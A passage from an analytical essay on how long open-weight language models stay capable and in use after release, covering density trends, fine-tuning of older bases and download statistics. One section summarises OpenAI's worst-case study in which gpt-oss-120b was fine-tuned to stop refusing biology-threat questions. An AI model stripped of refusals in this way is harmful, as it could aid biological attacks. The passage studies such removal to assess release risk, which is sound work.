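with t in days and B a constant. It therefore doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B came out in September 2023, and four months later MiniCPM matched it with 2.4 billion.

If the trend holds, the wait for a small model to match a large one is

wait = 3.3 months × log₂(large size / small size)

The formula predicts that a 35-billion-parameter model will match an older 235-billion-parameter one after 9 months, which is close to what happened with Qwen. Someone whose laptop can hold only 8 billion parameters would wait 16 months for a model that matches it. The formula is imprecise. It predicts that a 35-billion-parameter model would take 14 months to match R1-0528, but this took at most 9. Xiao and colleagues note that the growth rate varies with the choice of benchmarks and reference models. They also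 found that compressing an existing model usually lowers its density, so a small model that equals an old large one will normally have to be newly trained.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses a later estimate of the doubling time, about 3.5 months, which hardly changes these waits. But Li also found that factual recall doesn't follow the densing law. Better training can improve a model's reasoning without adding parameters, but an arbitrary fact, such as a minor museum's founding year, takes up space however good the training is. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to compare 100 open models with known release dates. After adjusting for model size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 percentage points per month, too little to distinguish from zero. The densing law would predict a rise of 1.29 points per month.

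A large old model may keep an advantage over a small new one for years on tasks that depend on rare facts. Web search removes much of that advantage, but not for someone who runs a model offline to avoid leaving traces. A new model as large as the old one would not be at a disadvantage on these tasks, provided its developer trained it on the same facts.

People who rent a model by the request care about its price rather than its size. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. If hacking followed the same trend, the simulated attack that cost AISI $46 with GLM-5.2 would cost between $5 and $9 a year later. An old model that people still choose because it is cheaper than its successors may therefore not keep that advantage for long.

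### What could slow new open models

These intervals will last only if developers keep publishing strong models, and some have begun to hold them back. Meta, whose Llama models were once among the strongest open ones, launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights. It scores 155.1 on the ECI, 3.5 points above Kimi K2.6. The open models in the table gained 9.4 points in 327 days, and at that pace they would need about four months after Kimi K2.6 to match Muse Spark. Alibaba also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. If published, it would have been the leading open model at the end of March 2026 with a score of 149.1, but GLM-5.1 passed it a week later. The further a withheld model is ahead of its open rivals, the more withholding it slows the rate at which newer open models overtake older ones.

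Delaying the publication of weights lengthens the interval between open models only once, unless the delays keep growing. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi, launched Kimi K3 before releasing its weights, which it had promised for the end of July 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. If every developer waited two months between launching a model and publishing its weights, the open model leading when the practice began would stay in the lead for two extra months. After that, new weights would appear as often as before.

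Chip restrictions could have a larger effect because they would hit many developers at once. Four Chinese companies made all six models in the ECI table. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for large amounts of advanced computing power that overseas data centres supply to Chinese companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely. The article relies on unnamed sources and describes Moonshot's expectation, not a measured delay.

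If Moonshot releases models less often, the time between records depends heavily on whether other developers slow down too. Suppose four developers each release a model every six months, evenly staggered, and every release sets a record. There are then eight records a year, or one every 1.5 months, which is close to the actual average. If only Moonshot's interval doubles, there are seven a year, or one every 1.7 months. If all four intervals double, there is one every three months. Even then, the wait for a clearly better model might not double, because developers that spend longer on each model may make bigger advances.

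American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. The Business Times reports that this is part of the reason Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. The new chip rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and says matches models three or four times that size. If such upgrades keep working, open models could continue to overtake each other for a while without new large training runs.

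Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors. A longer lag behind the frontier need not mean longer intervals between open models, since Chinese developers could fall further behind American ones and still overtake each other every two months. The chip rule is too recent for release dates to show whether that pace will continue, so a developer publishing weights in December 2026 cannot safely assume that the next better open model is only two months away.

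## Can an older model's improved versions keep pace with its successors?

A newer open model makes an older one irrelevant only if it also beats the older one's improved versions. One way to find out how good those versions could get is to spend heavily on improving a model and compare the result with its rivals. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before publishing the weights in August 2025.

### How far OpenAI could push gpt-oss

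In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues examined how capable a determined attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, and whether the result would exceed existing models. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team that could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. They used OpenAI's best in-house methods, which few real attackers could match.

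For biology, they trained the model to stop refusing, to search the web and to solve specialist problems. The table compares the resulting model with o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI, and with the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | 1 point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
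| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Written answers on creating biological threats | Lower | Within the noise of all three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

On four more tests, run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with a web browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio to include. Some of the improvement came from removing refusals rather than from new skill, since the released gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them.

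Extra training improved gpt-oss's hacking much less. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Other techniques, such as having the model pick the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The released model had never refused the hacking tasks, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work with tools, so little easy improvement remained. Wallace and colleagues compared the hacking scores only with o3's, so we can't tell from their results where gpt-oss stood among open models.

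The fine-tuned model may lead in biology largely because its open rivals haven't had equivalent training. When the models were compared as released, with gpt-oss not using a browser, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most tests. Kimi K2 might have led instead if someone had spent the same money on it.

The study did not try even all the methods available in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they did not try adding back the biology texts OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Zhang wants evaluators to specify an attacker's skills, budget, and time horizon before testing. OpenAI specified a budget for its hypothetical attacker but no time horizon. Someone who downloads gpt-oss now and waits until 2028 can use whatever methods other people have invented by then.

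### A 2024 model that retook the lead

Later methods can add a lot to an older model, as they did with Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released it in July 2024, before there were strong open reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released one, R1, in January 2025. *Llama-Nemotron* (2025) describes how Nvidia cut the Llama model from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion, taught it to reason by training it on R1's worked answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, mostly on science and mathematics. Nvidia released the result, Llama-Nemotron Ultra, in April 2025.

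| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | After imitating R1 | Llama-Nemotron Ultra | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 43.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 66.2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Arena-Hard (quality of chat replies) | 66.2 | not reported | 87.0 | 92.0 |

Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra first among open models that month, according to Nvidia's report. Ultra also beat Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's successor to Llama 3.1, by 76.0 to 69.8 on GPQA-Diamond, though Maverick was not a reasoning model. So a nine-month-old model could, with retraining, match or beat the best open models of the time.

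Seven weeks later, DeepSeek retook the lead with R1-0528, for which it reported a score of 81.0 on GPQA-Diamond. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) attributes the update's better reasoning to more computing power and better algorithms in post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Nvidia had used the same kind of training to improve Llama.

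R1 also helped the older model catch up. Training Llama to imitate R1 closed most of the gap, and reinforcement learning then raised its performance above R1's. Once a better open model is published, developers can use its outputs to train any older one. A rise in B can therefore raise A, an effect the earlier worked example left out.

An attacker like the one OpenAI imagined could have afforded at least part of this work. The main round of reinforcement learning took about 140,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $280,000 to $420,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour. The earlier stages, failed attempts and engineers' time would add a good deal more. But Nvidia published the weights, the post-training data and the code, so others can start from Ultra without paying for any of that work.

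### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A similar case from 2026 involves Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January. By March it was no longer the top open model on Artificial Analysis's general index, where, as *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports, Z.ai's GLM-5 scored 50 to its 47. Cursor nevertheless used K2.5 as the base for its coding model Composer 2. It trained K2.5 further on a large body of code, then applied reinforcement learning in a copy of the software its customers use. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores, all from Cursor's own tests:

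| Coding test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 42.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 59.6 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 66.9 |

Composer 2 went from well behind GLM-5 to ahead of it on all three benchmarks, though the size of its lead is less certain. The lead is biggest on CursorBench, which Cursor built from its own engineers' work and ran in the software that Composer had trained in. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Z.ai used its own setup and reports 73.3 for GLM-5, which would reduce Composer's lead to 0.4 points.

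Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the same base as Composer 2. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor's Composer 2.5* (2026) gives it a score of 62 on an index of coding agents, up from 48 for Composer 2. Only agents running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ranked higher. Those are closed models, so any agent in the ranking that ran an unmodified open model scored lower than Composer 2.5. Most of the 14-point gain came from one of the index's three benchmarks, a set of difficult software problems on which the score rose from 12% to 47%. The other two scores rose by 2 and 3 points. Still, this independent test placed a model built on a January base near the top of the field in May, a month after Moonshot had released that base's successor, K2.6.

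Cursor reports that about 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 went into its own work and the rest into Moonshot's original model, K2.5. Cursor therefore used nearly six times as much computing power to improve K2.5 as Moonshot used to make it (85/15 ≈ 5.7). Davidson and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Composer 2.5 is closer to a new model that starts from old weights than to a typical fine-tuned one, and OpenAI's imagined attacker could hardly have paid for it.

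Outsiders cannot download Composer 2.5 either, because Cursor offers it only inside its own product. It shows how much experts can improve K2.5, but anyone who wants a private copy of a similarly improved model still has to make it themselves. Cursor has at least described much of its method.

### Why new methods rarely favour the older model for long

Most methods for improving a language model do not depend on which model it is. Cursor gave versions of a much smaller Qwen model three different amounts of its extra training on code, then gave each version the same reinforcement learning. The better a version had become at predicting code, the more it gained from the reinforcement learning. Anyone with such a method can apply it to the best base model available, and Cursor compared several candidates before choosing K2.5. When a new method lifts an old model above a newer one, the old model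 stays ahead only until somebody uses the method on the newer one.

Newer models are also often released with the improvement method already built in, so large gains on an old model are easy to misread. Llama 3.1 gained 33 points on GPQA-Diamond, but 28 of them only brought it level with R1, which was a reasoning model from the start. OpenAI's small gains on hacking are consistent with this, since gpt-oss had already received most of the training an attacker would want to add.

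A series of mathematics competitions allows a rough comparison between a newer model and a heavily improved older one. According to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), the 2025 winner solved 34 of 50 problems after custom training on 540,000 problems, using 64 attempts at each question. In 2026, an entry that used a newer model with no extra training solved 42, with eight attempts at each. The problems change each year, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a year of progress in open models seems to have helped more than the earlier team's specialised training.

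There may also be a limit to how much fine-tuning can improve a given base model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 versions of language models. For each level of computing power used in a base model's original training, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of fine-tuned versions exceed. They divided the models from mid-2022 to March 2025 into four periods and checked whether each period's estimate held in the next. On four of six benchmarks, most of them tests of knowledge and general reasoning, it held to within two percentage points. On competition mathematics, the estimated score kept rising.

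This would explain why newer models usually overtake improved versions of older ones. A released model's original training is fixed, so on tasks where performance has a stable limit, its derivatives soon have little left to gain, while new models are trained with more computing power and start from a higher level. An older model can keep improving at mathematics, but so can every other model with similar training.

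I would not rely on the ceiling for a horizon of several years, though.

The four periods end just before Llama-Nemotron Ultra's release. Ultra gained 33 points on GPQA, one of the four benchmark families that had looked stable. Nvidia's test let the model reason at length, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise the ceiling. The ceiling seems to describe what fine-tuners can do between major inventions, and a long-term forecast has to allow for those inventions too.

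### When an older model can keep an advantage

Methods that depend on a model's internal design spread more slowly. Nvidia shrank Llama with a technique called Puzzle, which tries replacing each part of a network with alternatives that need less computation and keeps the best combination. In Llama, this mostly meant removing some attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other, and narrowing the layers between them. OpenAI's gpt-oss has a different design, called a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each word. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (2026) describes a version of Puzzle for this design, which removes some of the experts and limits how much earlier text some attention layers can use. The resulting 88-billion-parameter model produces about 1.5 times as much text per second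 as the original under the same limit on delay.

That paper appeared six months after gpt-oss, which is longer than most open models hold the lead. During such a gap, an old model can have a useful tool that its successors lack. This tool reduces the computing resources a model needs but doesn't make it more capable, so it matters mainly to people with limited hardware. Gaps like this may get longer if designs diverge. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes Nvidia's own 2026 flagship, which combines attention with a different mechanism called Mamba. A technique that edits attention layers may need rethinking for that design.

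Heavy investment in one family of models can also keep an old base competitive. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released in December 2024. R1-0528 extended that line, so the best open model of late May 2025 had a five-month-old base. But DeepSeek would have had V3's weights even if it hadn't published them, and could still have released R1-0528. Publishing a model's weights therefore adds to risk through what it allows other people to build, rather than through the developer's own later models.

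Outsiders can also become attached to a base. Cursor stayed with K2.5 for Composer 2.5 even though K2.6 was already out, presumably because it had a working training system and months of experience with the older model. But sponsors can leave, and an old base that depends on a single rich one can then fall behind quickly. Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. Nvidia has moved from Llama to a design of its own.

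### What a fair comparison would include

To show whether an old model is keeping pace, a tester needs four scores from the same date:

- the old model as released
- its best improved version
- the best new open model as released
- the new model after the same extra training.

Nvidia and Cursor each published the first three scores but not the fourth. Without it, nobody can tell whether the old base was still as good as the new one or had more money spent on it. For the Llama case, the closest substitute for the missing score is R1-0528's. It beat Ultra's, but DeepSeek did not follow Nvidia's recipe or disclose an equal budget.

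The costs of the extra training and of running the model have to match too. Once somebody publishes the result, the extra training costs everyone else almost nothing. Running costs still differ, because Ultra fits on a server with eight H100 chips, whereas Nvidia needed eight H200s, which have more memory, to run R1. For someone with only the H100 server, Ultra's competitor in April 2025 was the best new model that would fit on it, and Ultra may have kept its lead over such models for longer.

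The test should also cover the dangerous task itself, with questions that no developer has seen. Llama and K2.5 caught up in mathematics, science and programming, but that is weak evidence about whether an old model could catch up in virology. OpenAI did test dangerous skills, but on a model it was about to release, before new methods had time to appear. Its experiment would be more informative now. By December 2026 gpt-oss-120b is sixteen months old, and a team with the same seven-figure budget could retrain it with current methods, do the same with a recent open model of similar running cost, and compare the two on the original biology and hacking tests. Repeating this every year would show how the gap changes as a model ages, which developers need to know to choose a horizon.

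## Do people keep using open models after better ones appear?

An older model's improved versions add to risk only if people still use them, and the evidence on use looks contradictory. People stop discussing most open models within weeks. Meta's Llama models fell from over a third of the traffic in one ranking of open models to none in a year. Yet the most downloaded models on Hugging Face are years old, and people were still building new versions of Llama in 2026.

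The figures conflict mostly because they count different things. People who pay for models by the request seem to switch to another model within about a year. People who download a popular language model and build on it keep using it for much longer, probably two years or more.

### Six weeks of conversation

Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025) give the shortest estimate in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*. They collected records of 1,122,334 models on Hugging Face between May 2022 and December 2024, along with every comment and pull request (a proposed change to a model's files). Activity on a model lasted 43 days on average. Even among models with at least 100 days of activity, comments peaked right after release, fell steeply, and levelled off at a low rate after about 50 days. Larger communities tended to shrink more consistently than smaller ones.

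In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) repeated this figure as a "mean engagement duration" of about six weeks and concluded that developers must update their models often to stay relevant. But the figure doesn't show how long people use a model. Many of the comments came from people who were having trouble running a model on their own computers, and someone whose model works has little reason to come back and say so. Only 8.5% of the models had any comments or pull requests, and those averaged about three each (317,669 / 94,997 ≈ 3.3), so the length of "engagement" for a typical model in that group depends on when two or three people happened to write.

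Recently released models also lower the average. The data end on 10 December 2024, so a model released that November has only a few weeks of recorded activity, even if people kept discussing it after that. Developers released about fifteen times as many models in the last three months of the data as in the first three, so many of the models were recent.

Choksi and colleagues followed models made for MLX, Apple's software for running AI on its own computers. Activity on each model soon faded and then picked up on the next release, a pattern they call nomadic. Models for art, finance and role-playing showed the same pattern. They suggest it is as if the community around an ordinary open-source project left for a rival copy every 50 days. This is decent evidence that enthusiasts move to new releases. If the people who leave are the ones who write an old model's guides and make its derivatives,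 its improvement may also slow early. People did keep discussing a few models, including Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4.

Likes, which Hugging Face users give to models they want to recommend or find again, also come early. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected nearly 19,000 likes in its first three months, about two-thirds of them (over 13,000) in the first month, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese press account of the platform's autumn report. But likes are a poor measure of how much a model is used. In the first seven months of 2026, only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded.

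### Llama's fall on OpenRouter

OpenRouter provides better evidence of a rapid decline because it measures how much models are used. The service passes requests from apps to models hosted by many companies and counts the tokens (word fragments) that the models read and write. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) used OpenRouter's figures for the ten most-used open models each month. Among these models, Meta's share of tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later, when DeepSeek had 31.1% and the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%.

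Zero means that no Llama model made the top ten. Llama models ranked lower would not be counted, even if together they had more traffic than the model in tenth place. Lambert and Brand warn that the list can undercount organisations whose use is spread over many models, as Meta's probably was. Still, Llama's figure fell from over a third to zero in twelve months, and it would be surprising if the cut-off explained most of that.

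It is less certain how far that result applies to other users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter's data in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because they found its selection of models and its user base limited, and its figures skewed towards models that people cannot easily rent elsewhere. Switching is also unusually easy on OpenRouter, since a customer may only have to change a model's name in a program. Someone who runs a model on their own server has to download the new one, test it, and perhaps repeat the fine-tuning. OpenRouter's users therefore probably switch about as fast as any users do.

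### Why the download charts are full of old models

None of the 25 most downloaded models of 2026 came out that year, and thirteen dated from 2022, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarises Hugging Face's *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations* (14 August 2026). This appears to be strong evidence that new models do not quickly make old ones irrelevant.

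The download chart mostly concerns a different kind of model from gpt-oss-120b. The leader, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find other texts with a similar meaning. It cannot write sentences or help anyone plan an attack. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* puts its downloads at about 1.55 billion in seven months. Half of all downloads on the platform are of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, about a three-hundredth of the size of gpt-oss-120b.

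theCUBE Research argues that companies build small, stable models into search and document systems and then leave them there. This shows that people don't necessarily replace a working component when a better one comes out. But an embedding model in a company's search engine has a narrow job that may not have changed since 2022. People ask general-purpose language models to do harder things every year, so they have more reason to upgrade.

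Some downloads come from automated software tests rather than users. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, has tests that check each change to its code. Longpre and colleagues report that these tests download OPT-125M, a small Meta model from 2022 that hardly anyone uses for anything else. OPT-125M generates text, so removing embedding models from the chart would not remove all of these downloads.

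Download totals also depend heavily on how downloads are counted. The public counter that Lambert and Brand use goes up with every request for a model's files, including requests from scripts. Longpre and colleagues, some of whom work at Hugging Face, used internal records and counted at most one download per user per day. By their count, the 851,000 models they studied had 2.2 billion downloads in total between June 2020 and August 2025. The public counter recorded 70% of that number for one model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, in seven months. The platform has grown since, but much of the difference probably comes from machines fetching the same files repeatedly.

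### A filter that hides old models

Even counting only one download per user per day, models from before 2023 had a suspiciously large share of the total. Longpre and colleagues therefore applied a "Rolling Window Filter", which counts a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. They wanted to know which companies and countries hold power in the market for open models. The filter makes sense for that purpose, because old test traffic would have made the market look as it did in 2021.

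The one-year filter removes the evidence needed to answer this question. It sets Llama 3.1's downloads to zero a year after release, even if people kept downloading the model. Longpre and colleagues justify the limit partly by noting that better or more efficient models usually appear well within a year. That is true, but it doesn't establish that people then stop using the older model, and a count that excludes later downloads can't show whether they do.

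The filter for models created between August 2024 and August 2025 still let in an old one. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, was the second most downloaded model in that group, with 2.4% of downloads compared with 2.8% for DeepSeek R1. A separate archive copy had another 1.1%, so the two copies together had more downloads than R1, the best-known open release of that year. These must be newer uploads of old weights, which the filter treated as new models. Some of the downloads may also be automated, but they show that filtering by upload date can count substantial use of an old model as use of a new one.

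Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) also counted only the first year after each model's release, and reported that people downloaded Llama 3.1 and 3.2 more than 500 million times in 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Lambert and Brand's count of 476 million downloads for all Llama models combined from November 2023 to March 2026. Perhaps only one of the counts includes copies that other people uploaded. Totals from different sources aren't comparable enough to subtract from one another or join into a single trend.

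A better filter would exclude embedding models and models that automated tests are known to download, and keep all others regardless of age. Longpre and colleagues have made this possible by publishing the weekly download history, along with a dashboard that shows the figures with and without the age filter.

### What happened to Llama

Llama is the best available test of how long people keep using a general-purpose language model. It was the most popular base for new derivatives in 2024, newer models clearly overtook it, and Meta has published few open models since Llama 4 in April 2025. Developers that keep releasing models, such as Alibaba, can't serve as a test because their totals combine old and new models.

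The table combines figures from Lambert and Brand with a later count from The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), an AI-written audit of Hugging Face's public download numbers. The audit credits each download to the original base model's developer, so downloads of a hobbyist's compressed copy of Llama count for Meta.

| Measure, for Meta's models | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens, OpenRouter's top ten open models | 37.4% (January 2025) | 0% (January 2026) |
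| Share of new derivatives | 44% (August 2024) | 11% (February 2026) |
| Share of language-model downloads | about 16% (September 2025) | 4.6% (September 2026) |
| Language-model downloads in 30 days | 50.7 million (September 2025) | 40.8 million (September 2026) |

The 16% follows from the audit's other numbers. If 40.8 million is 4.6% of all downloads, the total is about 887 million. That total had grown 2.8-fold in a year, so it was about 317 million a year earlier, and 50.7 million is 16% of that.

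Meta's share of downloads fell by more than two-thirds, but its number of downloads fell by only 19%. Most of the drop in share came from growth in downloads of other models, above all Qwen, which had 51% of downloads by September 2026. Share matters to an investor comparing companies, but the number of people using a model matters more for risk, because growth in the use of other models doesn't make continued use of that one any safer.

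At that rate of decline, Llama's monthly downloads would take about three years to halve (ln 2 / ln(50.7/40.8) ≈ 3.2 years). This estimate extrapolates from only two points, and automated traffic, such as downloads of OPT-125M that Meta's total may include, could make it too long. If automated downloads held steady at 20 million a month, the rest would have fallen by about a third, from 30.7 million to 20.8 million, and would halve in 1.8 years. Under either assumption, the decline is much slower than in OpenRouter's figures.

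Lambert and Brand track only mainline language models released since ChatGPT, so their count excludes OPT-125M. In their count, Llama's cumulative downloads rose from 323.7 million in September 2025 to 476.0 million in March 2026, or about 25 million a month, compared with an average of about 15 million a month up to September 2025. These figures suggest that people and machines were still downloading Llama in very large numbers after Qwen had passed it. The faster rate doesn't show that Llama was becoming more popular, because Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes only from the figures up to July 2025.

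New derivatives are stronger evidence of real use than downloads are, because automated tests download models but do not normally fine-tune one and publish the result. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies merely repackaged to run on a home computer. After those exclusions, Llama still accounted for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, when its newest major version was ten months old. Google's Gemma models, which also had few recent releases, had a similar share.

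Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's summer report as finding 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. Qwen had 69% of new derivatives when Llama had 11%, so if the same proportions held, people were publishing roughly 30 new Llama derivatives a day. This estimate is crude because Hugging Face may count repackaged copies that Lambert and Brand leave out, but even a third of it would be thousands of new derivatives a year of a family that newer open models have comprehensively beaten. Most are probably unremarkable, but a single good one can be shared with everyone.

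### Popularity does not follow the rankings

Llama might be a special case, since it was the first family that many programmers learned to use. But there are other signs that people don't simply pick the open model with the highest score.

Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with a target for its size and age, since small models always attract more downloads and older ones have had more time to accumulate them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had around 17 to 20 times its target, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of its own, even though it once led open models on the ECI and gpt-oss-120b never did. DeepSeek's model is several times larger and so needs more hardware, which may explain some of the gap, although the size adjustment should account for part of that effect. Licences, trust in the developer, and good support in popular software probably explain much of the rest.

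Old small models also remain popular when their successors come out. In February 2026, the month Alibaba released Qwen3.5, six small models from its ten-month-old Qwen3 series had 32.9 million downloads. That was slightly more than all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai combined. One month is too soon to tell whether Qwen3.5 would replace them. Small models also attract the most automated traffic, but it would be odd if that accounted for nearly all of these downloads.

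Lambert and Brand think all the available usage data show much the same pattern as downloads. They seem to be right about which family is ahead, since every measure moved from Llama towards Chinese models in 2025. But the measures differ on how much people still use a family after it falls behind. Llama's share was zero in one dataset and 11% in another at almost the same time, because the first recorded the busiest rented models and the second recorded the models people chose to build on.

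### One download, many users

A more basic problem is that download counts record when someone gets a copy of a model, but not how many people use that copy or for how long. Someone who downloaded Llama 3.1 in 2024 and has run it offline ever since is counted once, in 2024. Cursor needed only one copy of Kimi K2.5 to build Composer 2 for all of its customers. Cloud companies also keep their own copies of popular models, so Hugging Face doesn't count their customers' use.

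A model can gain users while its monthly downloads fall. Suppose 1,000 people download a model in its first month, and the number of new downloaders halves every month after that, to 500, 250, 125, 63 and 31. If everyone keeps using the model for a year, it has 1,969 users in the sixth month, almost twice as many as in the first, even though monthly downloads have fallen by 97%. If everyone instead stops using it after a month, the number of users falls as fast as the number of downloads, but the download record is the same as before.

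This undercount is probably worst for the models with the most dangerous capabilities. The largest open models need servers, so a few companies and institutions download them and many people use each copy. According to theCUBE Research, models with over 100 billion parameters have had about 1% of all downloads, against 83% for those under one billion. These shares are a poor measure of how much either group is used. After the first download, almost no dataset would record someone running a harmful fine-tune in private, either.

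Official pages also undercount downloads, because other accounts upload copies and derivatives of the models. The Stochastic Parrot found that these uploads accounted for 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026, 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's. Someone who looked only at Mistral's official pages might therefore conclude that people had abandoned models they were still downloading elsewhere.

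### How long they stay in use

The evidence suggests that a popular general-purpose language model stays near the top of the rental market for about a year and is downloaded and fine-tuned on a large scale for at least a year and a half. In September 2026, Meta's models still had 40.8 million downloads a month, although Llama 4 was seventeen months old and Llama 3.1 was twenty-six months old. The totals are not split by version, but Llama 3.1 and 3.2 were the most widely used versions in 2025, so much of this demand is probably for models about two years old. A reasonable working estimate is two to three years of substantial use, with a smaller group of users continuing for longer.

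Few capable open chat models existed before Llama 2, so the longest possible record of their use is under three and a half years. The embedding models of 2022 show that a model can remain in heavy use for at least four years once companies have built it into their software. Language models may last as long in routine, fixed jobs such as sorting customer emails, but they may be replaced sooner in programming, where a better model saves its user time every day.

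This estimate also applies only to successful models. The AI Wire reports that about 86% of models on Hugging Face have had fewer than 200 downloads in total, so the typical open model barely has a period of use to measure. But a model near a danger threshold would probably attract attention because of its capability, so its developer can't assume that few people will use it. Llama is a more useful guide for that developer than the typical model, even though it is one unusually successful family.

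### The data that would settle it

A survival curve is the right tool for measuring how long models stay in use. Medical researchers use it to show what fraction of patients are still alive at each time after treatment. For models, it would show what fraction are still in use at each age. A researcher first has to decide what counts as in use, for example having at least a tenth of the model's peak monthly tokens. Unlike a simple average, the method properly accounts for young models, whose total time in use isn't yet known.

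Suppose 100 language models have all been out for at least a year, and 80 are still in use at the end of it. Only 40 of those 80 are old enough to have a second year of data, and 30 of the 40 are still in use at the end of that year. The estimated chance that a model lasts two years is

80/100 × 30/40 = 60%

Counting only the models known to have lasted two years gives 30 out of 100, or 30%, because it treats the 40 younger models as if people had stopped using them. The earlier calculation assumes that the younger models will last about as long as the older ones did, which may not be true if new releases are coming faster than before.

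Embedding models, image generators, small language models and large language models should each have a separate usage curve, because combining them produces the misleading chart of 2022 favourites. Each curve should include derivatives and copies on other accounts. It should also show an absolute measure alongside market share, because market share alone makes Llama seem to have almost vanished when its downloads have fallen by a fifth.

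To learn what people do when a better model appears, a researcher would measure time from the day an open model with similar running costs overtakes the old one, rather than from the old one's release, and compare use before and after. For example, if use of DeepSeek R1-0528 fell sharply once Qwen3 overtook it, its users were following the rankings, whereas a continued decline at the same gentle rate would mean that Qwen3 had made little difference to them.

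Researchers could build download curves for open models from existing data, though different counting rules would make the sources awkward to combine. Longpre and colleagues have published weekly downloads up to August 2025, and Lambert and Brand have saved daily totals since July 2025, so the two records overlap. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists release dates, recent and all-time downloads, and daily OpenRouter tokens for hundreds of open models.

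Records of use are harder to get. Cloud companies know how many tokens each old model still processes, and could publish monthly totals by model without revealing anything about their customers. Makers of software for running models at home could ask users to share which models they run. But the people who most want privacy would refuse, including some of the people a developer worries about. Researchers have to study those people's choice of model through the traces they leave elsewhere.

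## Do people who cause harm use older models, and why would they?

Some of the people a developer worries about advertise their work, publish it or leave other evidence behind. This evidence shows that people do cause harm with open models that better ones have surpassed, but not that they needed an old model. For each possible reason to choose one, the question is therefore whether a newer small model would have worked as well.

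Newer open models usually match an older model's low cost and work with the same familiar tools, either at release or within months. An older model can stay useful for much longer if it has a harmful skill that its successors never learned.

### The known cases

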